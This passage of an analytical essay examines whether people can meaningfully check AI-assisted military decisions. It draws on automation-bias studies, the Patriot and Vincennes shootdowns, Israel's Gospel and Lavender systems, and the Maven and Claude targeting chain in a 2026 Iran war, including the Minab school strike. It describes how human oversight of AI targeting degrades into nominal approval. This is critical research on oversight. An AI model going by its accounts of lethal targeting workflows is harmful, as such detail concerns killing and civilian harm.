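Later studies have had mixed results. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found no benefit from combining human and AI predictions about new businesses. Even adding the best human expert's predictions to the best model's did not improve them. But the researchers combined the predictions afterwards, so the people never discussed them with the models. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) reviews practical trials. In one retail experiment, automated forecasts did best when uncertainty was high and the time horizon short, while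 in another study people and AI together gave better estimates of how long tasks would take.

How people use the software may matter as much as which software they use. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) placed 78 people in teams of three, some with a language model and some without. The participants' own abilities predicted their results better than the model's test scores did. Some people adopted the model's answer, some used it to check their own guess, and others went back and forth with it. Participants chose these habits themselves, so the study cannot show whether teaching a weak forecaster to go back and forth with the model would help.

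Another approach is to have the person and the machine judge separately, which also limits automation bias. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) favours combining independent judgements over showing people the AI's answer first. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) studies a simple rule for doing this, using data that include forecasts of world events. A person and a machine each answer without seeing the other's response. If they agree, that answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides.

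A made-up example shows when this works. Suppose a radar contact is either hostile or harmless, the machine is right 90% of the time, each person is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The first person and the machine agree on the right answer 72% of the time and on the wrong one 2% of the time. They disagree in the other 26% of cases, and the second person settles 80% of those correctly. Together, they are right 92.8% of the time, compared with 90% for the machine alone.

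If each person is right only 70% of the time, the same rule gives 86.8% accuracy, which is worse than the 90% machine alone. People have to be right more than 75% of the time to improve on that machine. The gain also shrinks if people and machines tend to make the same mistakes, as they might when an enemy deceives both. The rule needs at least one human judgement every time, so it suits assessing an intelligence report much better than responding to an incoming missile.

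The Air Force's DASH experiments could show how machine and human decisions compare in a military setting. The Air Force designed the final demonstrations in DASH 2 to compare crews with and without software, but the published accuracy figures for DASH 2 and 3 mostly describe the machines' own recommendations. One participant in DASH 3, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, said some of the software's plans were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. The Air Force could show whether officers improved the plans by publishing how many were viable before and after the officers edited them.

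### What nobody has tested

Software has matched or beaten people at choosing weapons for known targets, drafting attack plans and forecasting public events. These tasks have fairly clear answers and a goal that someone else has already set. An army could reasonably let software produce first drafts of such work now, at least where it has time to check the result.

None of these experiments compared a human staff with an AI staff commanding the same force for several days against an enemy who adapts and lies. Nor did they test whether either staff would notice that the original plan no longer made sense. A machine that writes a good plan in a minute may still follow it for too long, as human staffs sometimes do.

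The political side of command is even less tested. Researchers could give people and models only the information available at the time of a past war and ask them whether a lawful strike was likely to split an alliance or ruin a negotiation. They would have to disguise the cases, because the models have been trained on accounts of those wars.

Ending a war may be the hardest task. The models in Payne's simulation never offered a concession, which is a bad sign, but the simulation gave little reason for one, since 86% of the games ended in a knockout.

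## Whether people can check decisions they cannot follow

Even software that plans better than officers makes mistakes, and armies rely on people to catch them. To do that, a person needs time to check, information that does not come from the software, enough skill to recognise an error, and the authority to refuse. An officer who lacks any of these can still approve a plan, so a log of approvals is weak evidence that anyone checked.

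Suppose software identifies a lorry as a rocket launcher and an officer has ten seconds to approve or reject a strike. If the file on the target takes two minutes to read, she can only guess whether the identification is correct.

With more time, a person checking a decision may find that the file contains only the software's summary and a photograph it selected. Careful reading might reveal a contradiction, but it won't show that the photograph is of the wrong vehicle. Finding that out takes another source, such as a patrol that drove past an hour earlier.

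The officer may have a second photograph but not know how to tell this type of launcher from an ordinary lorry, especially if software has identified vehicles for her since she joined. Or she may spot the mistake and approve the strike anyway, because a refusal requires a written explanation and her commander wants more strikes. Much of the argument over approvals in Gaza and Iran is about whether officers had the evidence and knowledge to spot mistakes, and the freedom to refuse.

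A checker can also err by refusing too much. Automation bias leads people to act on a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss a danger because no alarm sounded (an error of omission). The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads them to reject correct advice. If software gets 50 of 1,000 target nominations wrong, an officer who catches 60% of the errors stops 30 bad strikes. If she also refuses 10% of the correct nominations, she rejects 95 of them, and about three-quarters of her 125 refusals are mistakes. Whether her review does more good than harm depends on how much worse a bad strike is than a missed target.

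### Cadets and the public

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied these tendencies in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten more aircraft, with some features hidden and 7 or 10 seconds for each.

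In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then offered advice, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

Horowitz and Kahn expected a little knowledge of AI to be more dangerous than none. They scored each person's knowledge, familiarity and experience on a scale from 0 to 1. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20% at the bottom of the scale, rose to 25%, then fell to 16% at the top. But nobody scored above 0.86, where their fitted curve gives about 19%, close to the 20% at the bottom. The fall at high scores is therefore less certain than the rise.

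Switching was sometimes the right choice, since the advice was often correct. Among people who had done badly during practice, the rate of accurate use of the advice rose with AI background, from about 50% to nearly 70%.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured mistakes only in the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

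| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

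Wrong advice misled the cadets less than half as often, even though they probably gave more correct answers to begin with and so had more chances to be misled.

Kahn and colleagues call the last row algorithm aversion and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias in both groups. The figure probably overstates distrust, because it seems to include rounds in which the cadet's first answer already matched the correct advice and there was nothing to change. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in 44% of rounds, about 520 of these rounds should have included AI advice, and the comparison uses 516. Kahn and colleagues also warn that the measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

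West Point cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in training. The description made almost no difference to the young public sample. The cadets' training, which includes classes on AI and on decisions in war, may explain why they responded to it. Asking how well a system has been tested is a good habit that schools can teach, but it didn't help in this experiment because the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right.

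Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot show that training caused the difference. West Point selects its students, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. The cadets also took the survey three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. When the researchers adjusted for AI background, trust in AI, practice score, age and sex, being a cadet still made a difference, but none of those factors had a detectable effect. This is some evidence against the idea that knowing about AI protected them. Researchers could test training directly by teaching a randomly chosen half of the cadets before the task and the other half afterwards.

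Combat differs from the survey in ways that mostly make checking harder. The cadets had the evidence in front of them, whereas an officer may have to judge an inference from thousands of phone records. Nobody in the survey had been awake all night or had a commander demanding an answer. The survey also tested only errors of commission, so nobody had to notice a threat the machine had missed.

The AI's advice was also wrong about half the time. If a real system is wrong once in 1,000 outputs and an officer sees 20 a day, she will see an error about once every 50 days. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. As software improves, people may therefore find its remaining mistakes harder to catch.

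### The Patriot shootdowns

On the night of 22 March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. The Tornado appeared on their display as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply, and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

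Patriot's software had already used the missing reply, which looked like confirmation, to classify the Tornado as a missile. It identified missiles partly by their flight path and partly by their failure to answer identification queries. The Tornado's equipment for answering them had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. The software also defined anti-radiation missiles so broadly that a descending Tornado fitted the definition. The Patriot crew had little information that was independent of the machine. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

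More time would probably have saved the Tornado. The British inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence.

That training suited a heavy missile attack, which did not happen in this war. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights. If the software had detected every real missile and mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would still have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been false.

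After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before it fired again. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, explains how this contributed to another accident. Units put their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. Radar interference then created a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready". The officer only wanted to prepare them, but in automatic mode the order made the first available launcher fire. The interceptor's own sensor found no missile, locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

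Hawley does not say how much time there was for that decision, but he notes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get approval from outside the unit. More time would have helped only if the officer had used it to compare the track with another radar, or to ask what "ready" would do. An Army board thought there was enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers that judgment hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

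### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) records that the decision to fire came 7 minutes and 5 seconds after the ship first detected the airliner. Captain Rogers learned of a possible threat about four minutes before that decision and had less than a minute to make the final choice.

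The ship's consoles showed the airliner climbing steadily, but the crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. An operator had briefly picked up an identification code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. The code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at the airport the airliner had just left. Near the end of the encounter, a petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was losing height, although his own console showed it climbing. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed this on without looking at the console in front of him. The large screens the captain relied on could not display altitude.

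Navy medical specialists suggested that the petty officer had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who expects an attack rejects information that doesn't fit. The crew had reasons to expect one. Intelligence had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday, Iran had recently moved F-14s to that airport, and the airliner did not answer the ship's warnings. After the attack on the USS Stark a year earlier, the Navy had also made clear that captains did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first.

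More time alone would probably not have corrected the mistake. The aircraft stayed labelled as an F-14 for about four minutes while the consoles showed its correct altitude, and checking one would have taken seconds. Rogers had planned to shoot when the aircraft came within 20 miles, but he held his fire, and it was about nine miles away by the time he decided. Another minute at 380 knots would have brought it within three miles, and a captain who believed he faced a fighter could hardly have accepted that.

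Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, head of Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted this, because a fighter could still attack from 13,000 feet and the other signs of danger remained. If Crowe was right, a correct reading might not have saved the airliner.

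Kahn and colleagues describe the case as algorithm aversion, writing that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected that identification. The investigation supports the weaker claim that the crew ignored accurate sensor data, not a correct identification. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft.

The Patriot crew believed a wrong label and the Vincennes crew overlooked correct data, so neither teaching operators to trust machines more nor teaching them to trust machines less would have prevented both accidents. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) traces both to how armed forces develop and buy software. The details fit that explanation fairly well, since designers had chosen Patriot's broad definition of a missile and left altitude off the Vincennes's screens long before the accidents.

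### Four remedies

A forced delay stops an operator from approving an action too quickly. The Tornado case supports using one, because the picture would probably have changed while the crew waited. The Vincennes case shows that people can waste a delay, and the F/A-18 case shows that a pause is dangerous if the command that ends it also fires the weapon. Giving the operator a task would help, such as reading the altitude aloud from her own console before the system accepts an approval.

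A second opinion helps most when it is independent, as does a human judgement paired with a machine's. On the Vincennes, three other crew members supported the report that the aircraft was descending, but investigators could not establish that they had reached that view independently. Crowe recommended that a senior air-warfare officer confirm important reports, especially those that change the situation as the captain is about to fire. Limiting the check to such reports would save a good deal of time.

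Systems can also display their uncertainty. The cadets did pay attention to how well tested an adviser was, but a general description cannot show which answers are wrong. Patriot could have shown that it based its label on a broad flight profile and a missing reply. However, Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that the most effective designs make people verify answers for themselves.

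A plain measurement may be more useful than a probability. Crowe suggested looking at ways to show "ascending" or "descending" on the captain's large screen. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, expected psychological testing of Aegis operators and changes to the displays.

Real errors are rare, so the software can plant test errors among its outputs. If an officer sees 20 outputs a day and the software adds one false output for every 50, she meets a planted error about every two and a half days, compared with a real one every 50 days. Her unit also learns how many planted errors she catches. If she catches 60 of 100, her long-run catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%.

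The closest evidence comes from Patriot training. After 2003 the Army added incidents like the shootdowns and taught trainees to question the system's labels. This helped, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still happened in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. Planted errors would therefore have to vary, or operators might learn to recognise only the planted ones. During live operations, the software must also keep every false target away from the weapons, because a Patriot in automatic mode destroyed the F/A-18 in response to a false track.

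*AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) proposes requiring human verification of lethal actions, reports afterwards on where AI worked or failed, and independent boards to investigate failures. Verification slows an attack but could prevent a mistake during it. The reports and investigations take no time during a battle, but they can prevent only later mistakes.

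### Giving back the time

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force restored human checking by forbidding Patriot batteries to fire without its approval, even in self-defence. Hawley says the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for batteries to get approval. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

The same problem affects slower decisions. If an officer needs 10 minutes to identify a target by herself and software does it in a second, she may still have to find and read most of the same evidence to check the answer independently. If that takes 8 minutes, the software saves only 2. If she reads only the software's summary, she saves most of the 10 minutes but hardly checks the answer.

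Armies can check only some of the answers. In the earlier example, the officer caught 30 of the 50 errors by checking all 1,000 nominations. At 8 minutes per nomination, that takes 133 hours. Checking a random tenth takes 13 hours but catches only about 3 errors. If the software flags doubtful answers well enough that the tenth she checks contains half the errors, she catches 15, but she still misses the errors among the answers it did not flag.

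Some checks take hardly any time. Anyone who glanced at a console could have seen that the report of Flight 655 descending was wrong, because one number already on the screen was enough to disprove it. Checking an inference from phone records takes much longer, since no single number can disprove it. Armies can therefore keep a check in some very fast decisions, but checking some slower decisions may make them take even longer.

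People can also do more of the checking before a battle, as commanders do when they command by intent. The British inquiry thought Patriot's definition of a missile should have been narrower and based on the weapons Iraq had, and the Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. Neither change would have used any of the crew's one minute. Hawley accepts that a mass attack by ballistic missiles requires nearly autonomous defence, and warns that operators who trust the system too little could get in its way. Before people switch the system to automatic for such an attack, they have to find out how often it mistakes an aircraft for a missile.

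## What happened to human decisions in Gaza and in the 2026 Iran war

The Patriot crews of 2003 had to judge objects already in the air. In Gaza and Iran, officers used AI mostly to choose targets on the ground, many of them buildings, so they should have had more time to check the software's work. The main dispute about both wars is therefore how much checking they did. Governments have published little about this, and most of the detail comes from reporters and their anonymous sources.

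### Gospel and Lavender

Israel used two systems for different jobs in Gaza. Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) recommended buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender rated people.

Gospel addressed a shortage of targets. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) cites a finding by the Israeli magazine +972 that in earlier campaigns, at 100 to 200 targets a day, the air force ran out of targets worth hitting. According to Tech Brew, a former Israeli chief of staff said one of the country's AI systems could generate about 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 per year previously. By 1 November 2023 the military had announced 11,000 targets struck in Gaza, an average of 478 a day by Airwars' calculation. At 100 a day, one system would have supplied only about 2,300 of them, so the rest came from older lists or other systems, or the system's output had risen.

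The Israeli military said in November 2023 that Gospel gives an intelligence researcher a recommendation, which is meant to match the researcher's own identification. The sources who spoke to +972 said an operator took a very quick look before the strike.

The magazine's report on Lavender, from April 2024, drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a process that went roughly like this:

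1. The software learned from data on known militants, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be one.
2. Officers chose the score above which a person became a potential target. At its longest, the list had about 37,000 names.
3. Staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time.
4. The army then let officers use the list without examining the evidence behind each name.
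5. An officer took a last look at each name. One said he spent about 20 seconds, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.
6. Other software reported when the man had entered his home, and officers planned the strike.

If 10% of 37,000 names were wrong, the list included 3,700 people who were not militants. A check of the target's sex would catch only the women among them.

The Israeli military replied that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and the military's own directives. The two accounts are partly about different things, because the military described its rules and the officers described what they did. But they contradict each other on whether officers used the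 system's output as a list of people to attack. The military has not released any logs of what officers opened before each approval, which could settle the question.

The 20 seconds was how long the officer chose to spend on a target, or how long his superiors expected him to spend. Nothing in his account suggests that the target would have escaped if he had taken longer. Commentators have nevertheless made it sound like a deadline. Lacey writes in Small Wars Journal that Lavender reportedly worked so efficiently that commanders "had only 20 seconds to decide".

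The army could probably have spent longer on each review. Ten minutes on each of 37,000 names is about 6,200 hours of work, which 25 officers could finish in 31 eight-hour days. But the extra time would have helped only if each file contained more than a score and a phone number.

The most consequential human decisions came earlier and covered thousands of cases at once. Lowering the qualifying score adds names to the list without anyone considering them individually. A limit on civilian deaths likewise applies to many strikes at once. Academics writing for CNA report that Israel programmed Lavender and Gospel to accept up to 100 civilian deaths, and occasionally more, for one suspected Hamas fighter. The officers who spoke to +972 said commanders had authorised such limits and reserved the highest for senior Hamas figures. If the officers are right, people decided how many civilians a strike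 could kill, and software helped apply that decision faster than any staff could.

### From data to approval in Maven

The US military's Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources on one map and lets staff plan strikes from the same screen. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* counts 179 data sources feeding the version used in 2024 by US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the American campaign against Iran in 2026.

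Accounts by current and former officials in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) and by Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, suggest that a fixed target in Iran took this route:

1. Intelligence analysts and imagery specialists identified a site and entered it in a database. CENTCOM's list had grown over decades.
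2. Maven combined the entry with other data, and its models labelled objects in images for analysts to confirm.
3. Maven helped rank the targets and suggested weapons, and targeting specialists worked out how to strike.
4. Military lawyers examined the target.
5. In the last 24 to 48 hours, reviewers checked that it was still valid.
6. A commander approved the strike and a crew launched it.

Maven used Anthropic's language model, Claude, and reports differ on how much Claude did. According to The Decoder's summary, The Washington Post's sources said that Maven and Claude together suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) cites sources who said that tools like Claude flagged potential targets for commanders. Albergotti describes a smaller role for Claude, quickly scanning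 and summarising documents. It is therefore unclear whether a given suggestion came from Claude, from one of Maven's image models or from an analyst's old database entry.

Officials have talked mainly about the final decision to strike. According to *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, said a human always makes the final decision on what to strike and when. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions". Nobody has produced evidence that either statement is false. Lyngaas notes that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where AI may be used in the steps before them.

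### How fast the strikes came

The best-known figure, almost 900 strikes by the United States and Israel in the first 12 hours, is also the least official. Madan's *AI is actively involved in the war with Iran*, a copy of a Guardian article, gives this figure. The Al Habtoor Research Centre reports 900 *targets* instead, which is a different measure because several strikes may hit one target and one strike may use several bombs. Either figure is plausible, since the United States announced more than 1,000 targets for the first full day and Israel announced 500.

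The later totals have better sources. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the first-day American figure at a briefing reported in IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) lists more than 13,000 targets by 6 April, the 38th day. According to LatestLY, Caine said more than 4,000 of these were dynamic targets, which appeared during the fighting. The rest were presumably planned in advance.

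| Count | Whose | Kind of source | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 900 strikes in 12 hours | US and Israel | Press report | 48 seconds |
| Over 1,000 targets in 24 hours | US | Official briefing | 86 seconds |
| Over 13,000 targets in 38 days | US | Official fact sheet | 4.2 minutes |
| Over 4,000 dynamic targets in 38 days | US | Official briefing | 13.7 minutes |

Even at a rate of one strike every 48 seconds, people could have had time to think about each target. If 25 people worked in parallel, each could spend 20 minutes on a target and still keep up, since 25 × 48 seconds is 20 minutes. They could also have started long before the war. Caine called the first day the result of "months and in some cases years" of planning, and a commander can approve a building as a target days before the missile is launched.

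The strike rate doesn't show that the review was careful, either, because it would be the same however the strikes were approved. If one general had to approve all 900 strikes during those 12 hours, he had an average of 48 seconds for each, however many analysts worked below him. He might also have approved the whole list at once.

To find out, an investigator would need to know how many people worked at each step, when they opened and approved each file, and what evidence they looked at. The number of targets they refused would be especially useful, because 600 refusals out of 13,600 proposals would show that somebody was reading them, while no refusals would mean the review was probably a formality. None of these facts is public for Iran. The Pentagon declined to give specific examples of Maven's output from the war, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*.

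Articles about Iran often cite a staffing figure that comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Tech Brew applies the figure to Iran, but CSIS, which quotes the original assessment, does not. If 20 people had handled 1,000 targets on the first day, in two 12-hour shifts of ten, each target would have received an average of about 14 minutes of one person's time.

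### How much Maven and Claude sped things up

CSIS cites an anonymous official, from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, who said that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and language models added a fivefold increase. Lacey gives the reverse, with a factor of five for Maven and ten for Claude. The factors multiply to 50 in both versions, but neither source explains which part of targeting got faster, or whether "faster" means less time per target or more targets a day.

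CSIS also describes 1,000 targets in a day as ten times what was possible before Maven. That comparison is hard to assess, because the number of targets struck also depends on aircraft, missiles and distance. In September 2024, Israel said it struck 1,600 targets in one day in Lebanon, which is close to its bases.

The more specific claims are about paperwork. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told the Los Angeles Times that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. Drew Cukor, Maven's first director, has said analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

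If software eliminated the 97%, an analyst could study 33 times as many targets as briefly as before, or the same number for 33 times as long. The commander's demand for targets would determine which the analyst did.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, American Tomahawk missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, while Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers dead, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

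The school stood on land that had belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful armed force. Satellite images show that a fence separated the two by 2016 and that the school had its own entrance. By 2018 the school had brightly painted walls and a football pitch. It also had a website.

The Pentagon had still not released its investigation by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The following account therefore relies on anonymous officials, though several news organisations found much the same thing.

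In March The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary finding that the mistake began when officers at CENTCOM took the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. One analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

In July CNN reported that the targeting system flagged records that analysts had not updated for years. According to Antena 3's account of the CNN report, *Culisele atacului american*, adding a flagged site to the target list required a senior officer's approval, and senior officers gave it to save time. Aydogan (2026) adds in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* that analysts had updated records of the mobile and most threatening targets first, which left fixed sites like this one largely unverified.

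That order of work made sense for protecting American forces, since missile launchers can fire on them. But it meant that the targets people could most easily have checked or postponed got the least attention.

Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the site was already misclassified when it went into Maven, which then listed it among the recommended first-day targets. They also said that some CENTCOM staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Nobody has explained why they expected that. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

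If the officials are right, this was automation bias, specifically an error of omission. Their account is compatible with CNN's report of ignored warnings if the warnings reached the senior officers who built the list but not the staff who later worked from it. The public accounts don't establish whether that happened.

Albergotti's sources blamed people alone, and he argued in March that AI probably would not have made this mistake, because software can compare old and new satellite images or search the internet. His argument has some merit. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work says it has already caught some anomalies. But how people used the AI they had is a separate question, and Albergotti wrote six months before officials described the overreliance.

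The public accounts don't show whether Maven's ranking moved the site up the list, whether Claude processed anything about it, or whether staff would have looked more closely without Maven. Officials involved in the investigation said misplaced trust in AI contributed to the strike, but the evidence does not support saying that AI caused it or chose the school.

Staff cuts removed another chance to catch the error. CENTCOM's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and it did not review the site. Such reviews were routine but not required, and officials don't know whether one would have caught the error.

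By a rough calculation, there was probably enough time to check the targets. Searching for five minutes on each of the 1,000 first-day targets would have taken 83 hours, or a little over eight hours for the old ten-person team. Washington also chose the date of the attack. Very little would have been lost by leaving an unverified building off the first day's list, because it would still have been there the next day.

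United Nations investigators concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that the failure "went beyond negligence". They found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. The Pentagon declined to comment on their report.

### The hearing of 16 September

The notice for *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a congressional hearing held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, lists five witnesses from universities, research institutes and human rights groups. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing is better evidence of what critics want than of what happened in Minab.

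The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said that people often lack the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). She wanted tests that put operators under realistic time pressure and check whether they can interrupt the system.

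Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment warned against blaming AI for everything. He said it can also help verify intelligence and detect changes in images, and that when a machine is told to accept a certain level of civilian harm, people have set that limit. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, worried more about investigating strikes afterwards. Small changes in the data can greatly change some AI systems' output, and it may be impossible to reconstruct why such a system recommended a target.

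Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA made the most practical proposal. The Pentagon must already report civilian casualties to Congress every year, and she would require it to state whether AI was involved in each case. It may not be able to do that at present. The CNA commentary describes an American airstrike in February 2024 that killed a 20-year-old student. An official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting, but the military now says it has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific strikes.

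Klasing's rule would require staff to record which software was used on each target, and the same records would show how long people spent on each one. A week after the hearing, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials to complain that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it, according to *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026).

### Reacting, checking and understanding

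Neither war offers much evidence that people react too slowly to choose targets. The closest test is the 4,000 dynamic targets in Iran, which came up every 13.7 minutes on average. At that rate, a single reviewer on duty could have spent more than ten minutes on each. But the targets probably arrived in bursts, and a launcher may have left before the reviewer finished. The Pentagon could show how much human delay mattered by publishing how many of these targets escaped while a strike awaited approval and how many escaped while it awaited an aircraft.

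The evidence about checking is much worse for the people involved, but the two cases differ. In Minab, anyone with an internet connection could have discovered the school, and its presence alone was enough to disqualify the target. A high Lavender score is much harder to disprove, and a reviewer may still be unsure after seeing all the evidence. More staff and a later start date might well have prevented the Minab strike. In Gaza, the army would also have had to show its officers the evidence and accept that many names would stay unresolved.

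In these wars, armed forces had time to check AI-assisted targeting more thoroughly, at least for buildings, and apparently decided against it. The wars therefore don't show that people are unable to do the checking. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a human in the loop as a safeguard, because a commander who wants more targets can weaken the check without removing the person. It is also weak support for taking people out, because better staffing and rules might have fixed much of the problem.

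Understanding is harder to judge. American and Israeli forces killed Iran's supreme leader on the first day and struck more than 13,000 targets within six weeks. O'Connor writes that Cooper reportedly told Washington in July that the target list was mostly exhausted. In late November, Iran, now led by the dead leader's son, was still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tankers dared to use the Strait of Hormuz.

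Feldstein told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Targeting software produces what its users ask for, and nobody had asked it whether the strikes would end the war. This is the "should we?" question from Summers's account of British doctrine, applied to a whole campaign, and officers had months to consider it before the strikes began.

The outcome doesn't prove that a slower campaign would have gone better. The United States also failed to get what it wanted from several wars it fought without AI, and Iran might have held out against any air campaign. A fairer test would compare what commanders wrote before the war about the purpose of striking the first 5,000 targets with what they knew when they ordered strikes on the next 5,000. If their reasons had not changed although Iran was still fighting, the staff had kept up with the target list but not with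 whether the strikes were achieving their purpose.

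## What cognitive enhancement can add

The officers who approved the strike on the school in Minab needed somebody to look up the site rather than the ability to think faster. Enhancement makes more sense when people run out of time, as on the escort ship under attack by 40 drones, but even then its value depends on what is slowing them down.

### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In the game Twenty Questions, 20 good questions can pick out one thing from about a million (2<sup>20</sup>), so a player who thinks of something within a few seconds has produced about 20 bits.

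Typing gives a more careful estimate. An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second, and an average word has 5 characters. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry about 4.7 bits and the typist would produce 47 bits a second. But English is so predictable that readers can often guess the next letter, and each character carries only about 1 bit on average:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

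Typists depend on this predictability, and they slow down sharply when they copy random characters. Most people type at less than 10 bits a second. The New York Times (2024) reports that 168,000 volunteers in a Finnish study averaged 51 words a minute, which is about 4 bits a second by the same calculation.

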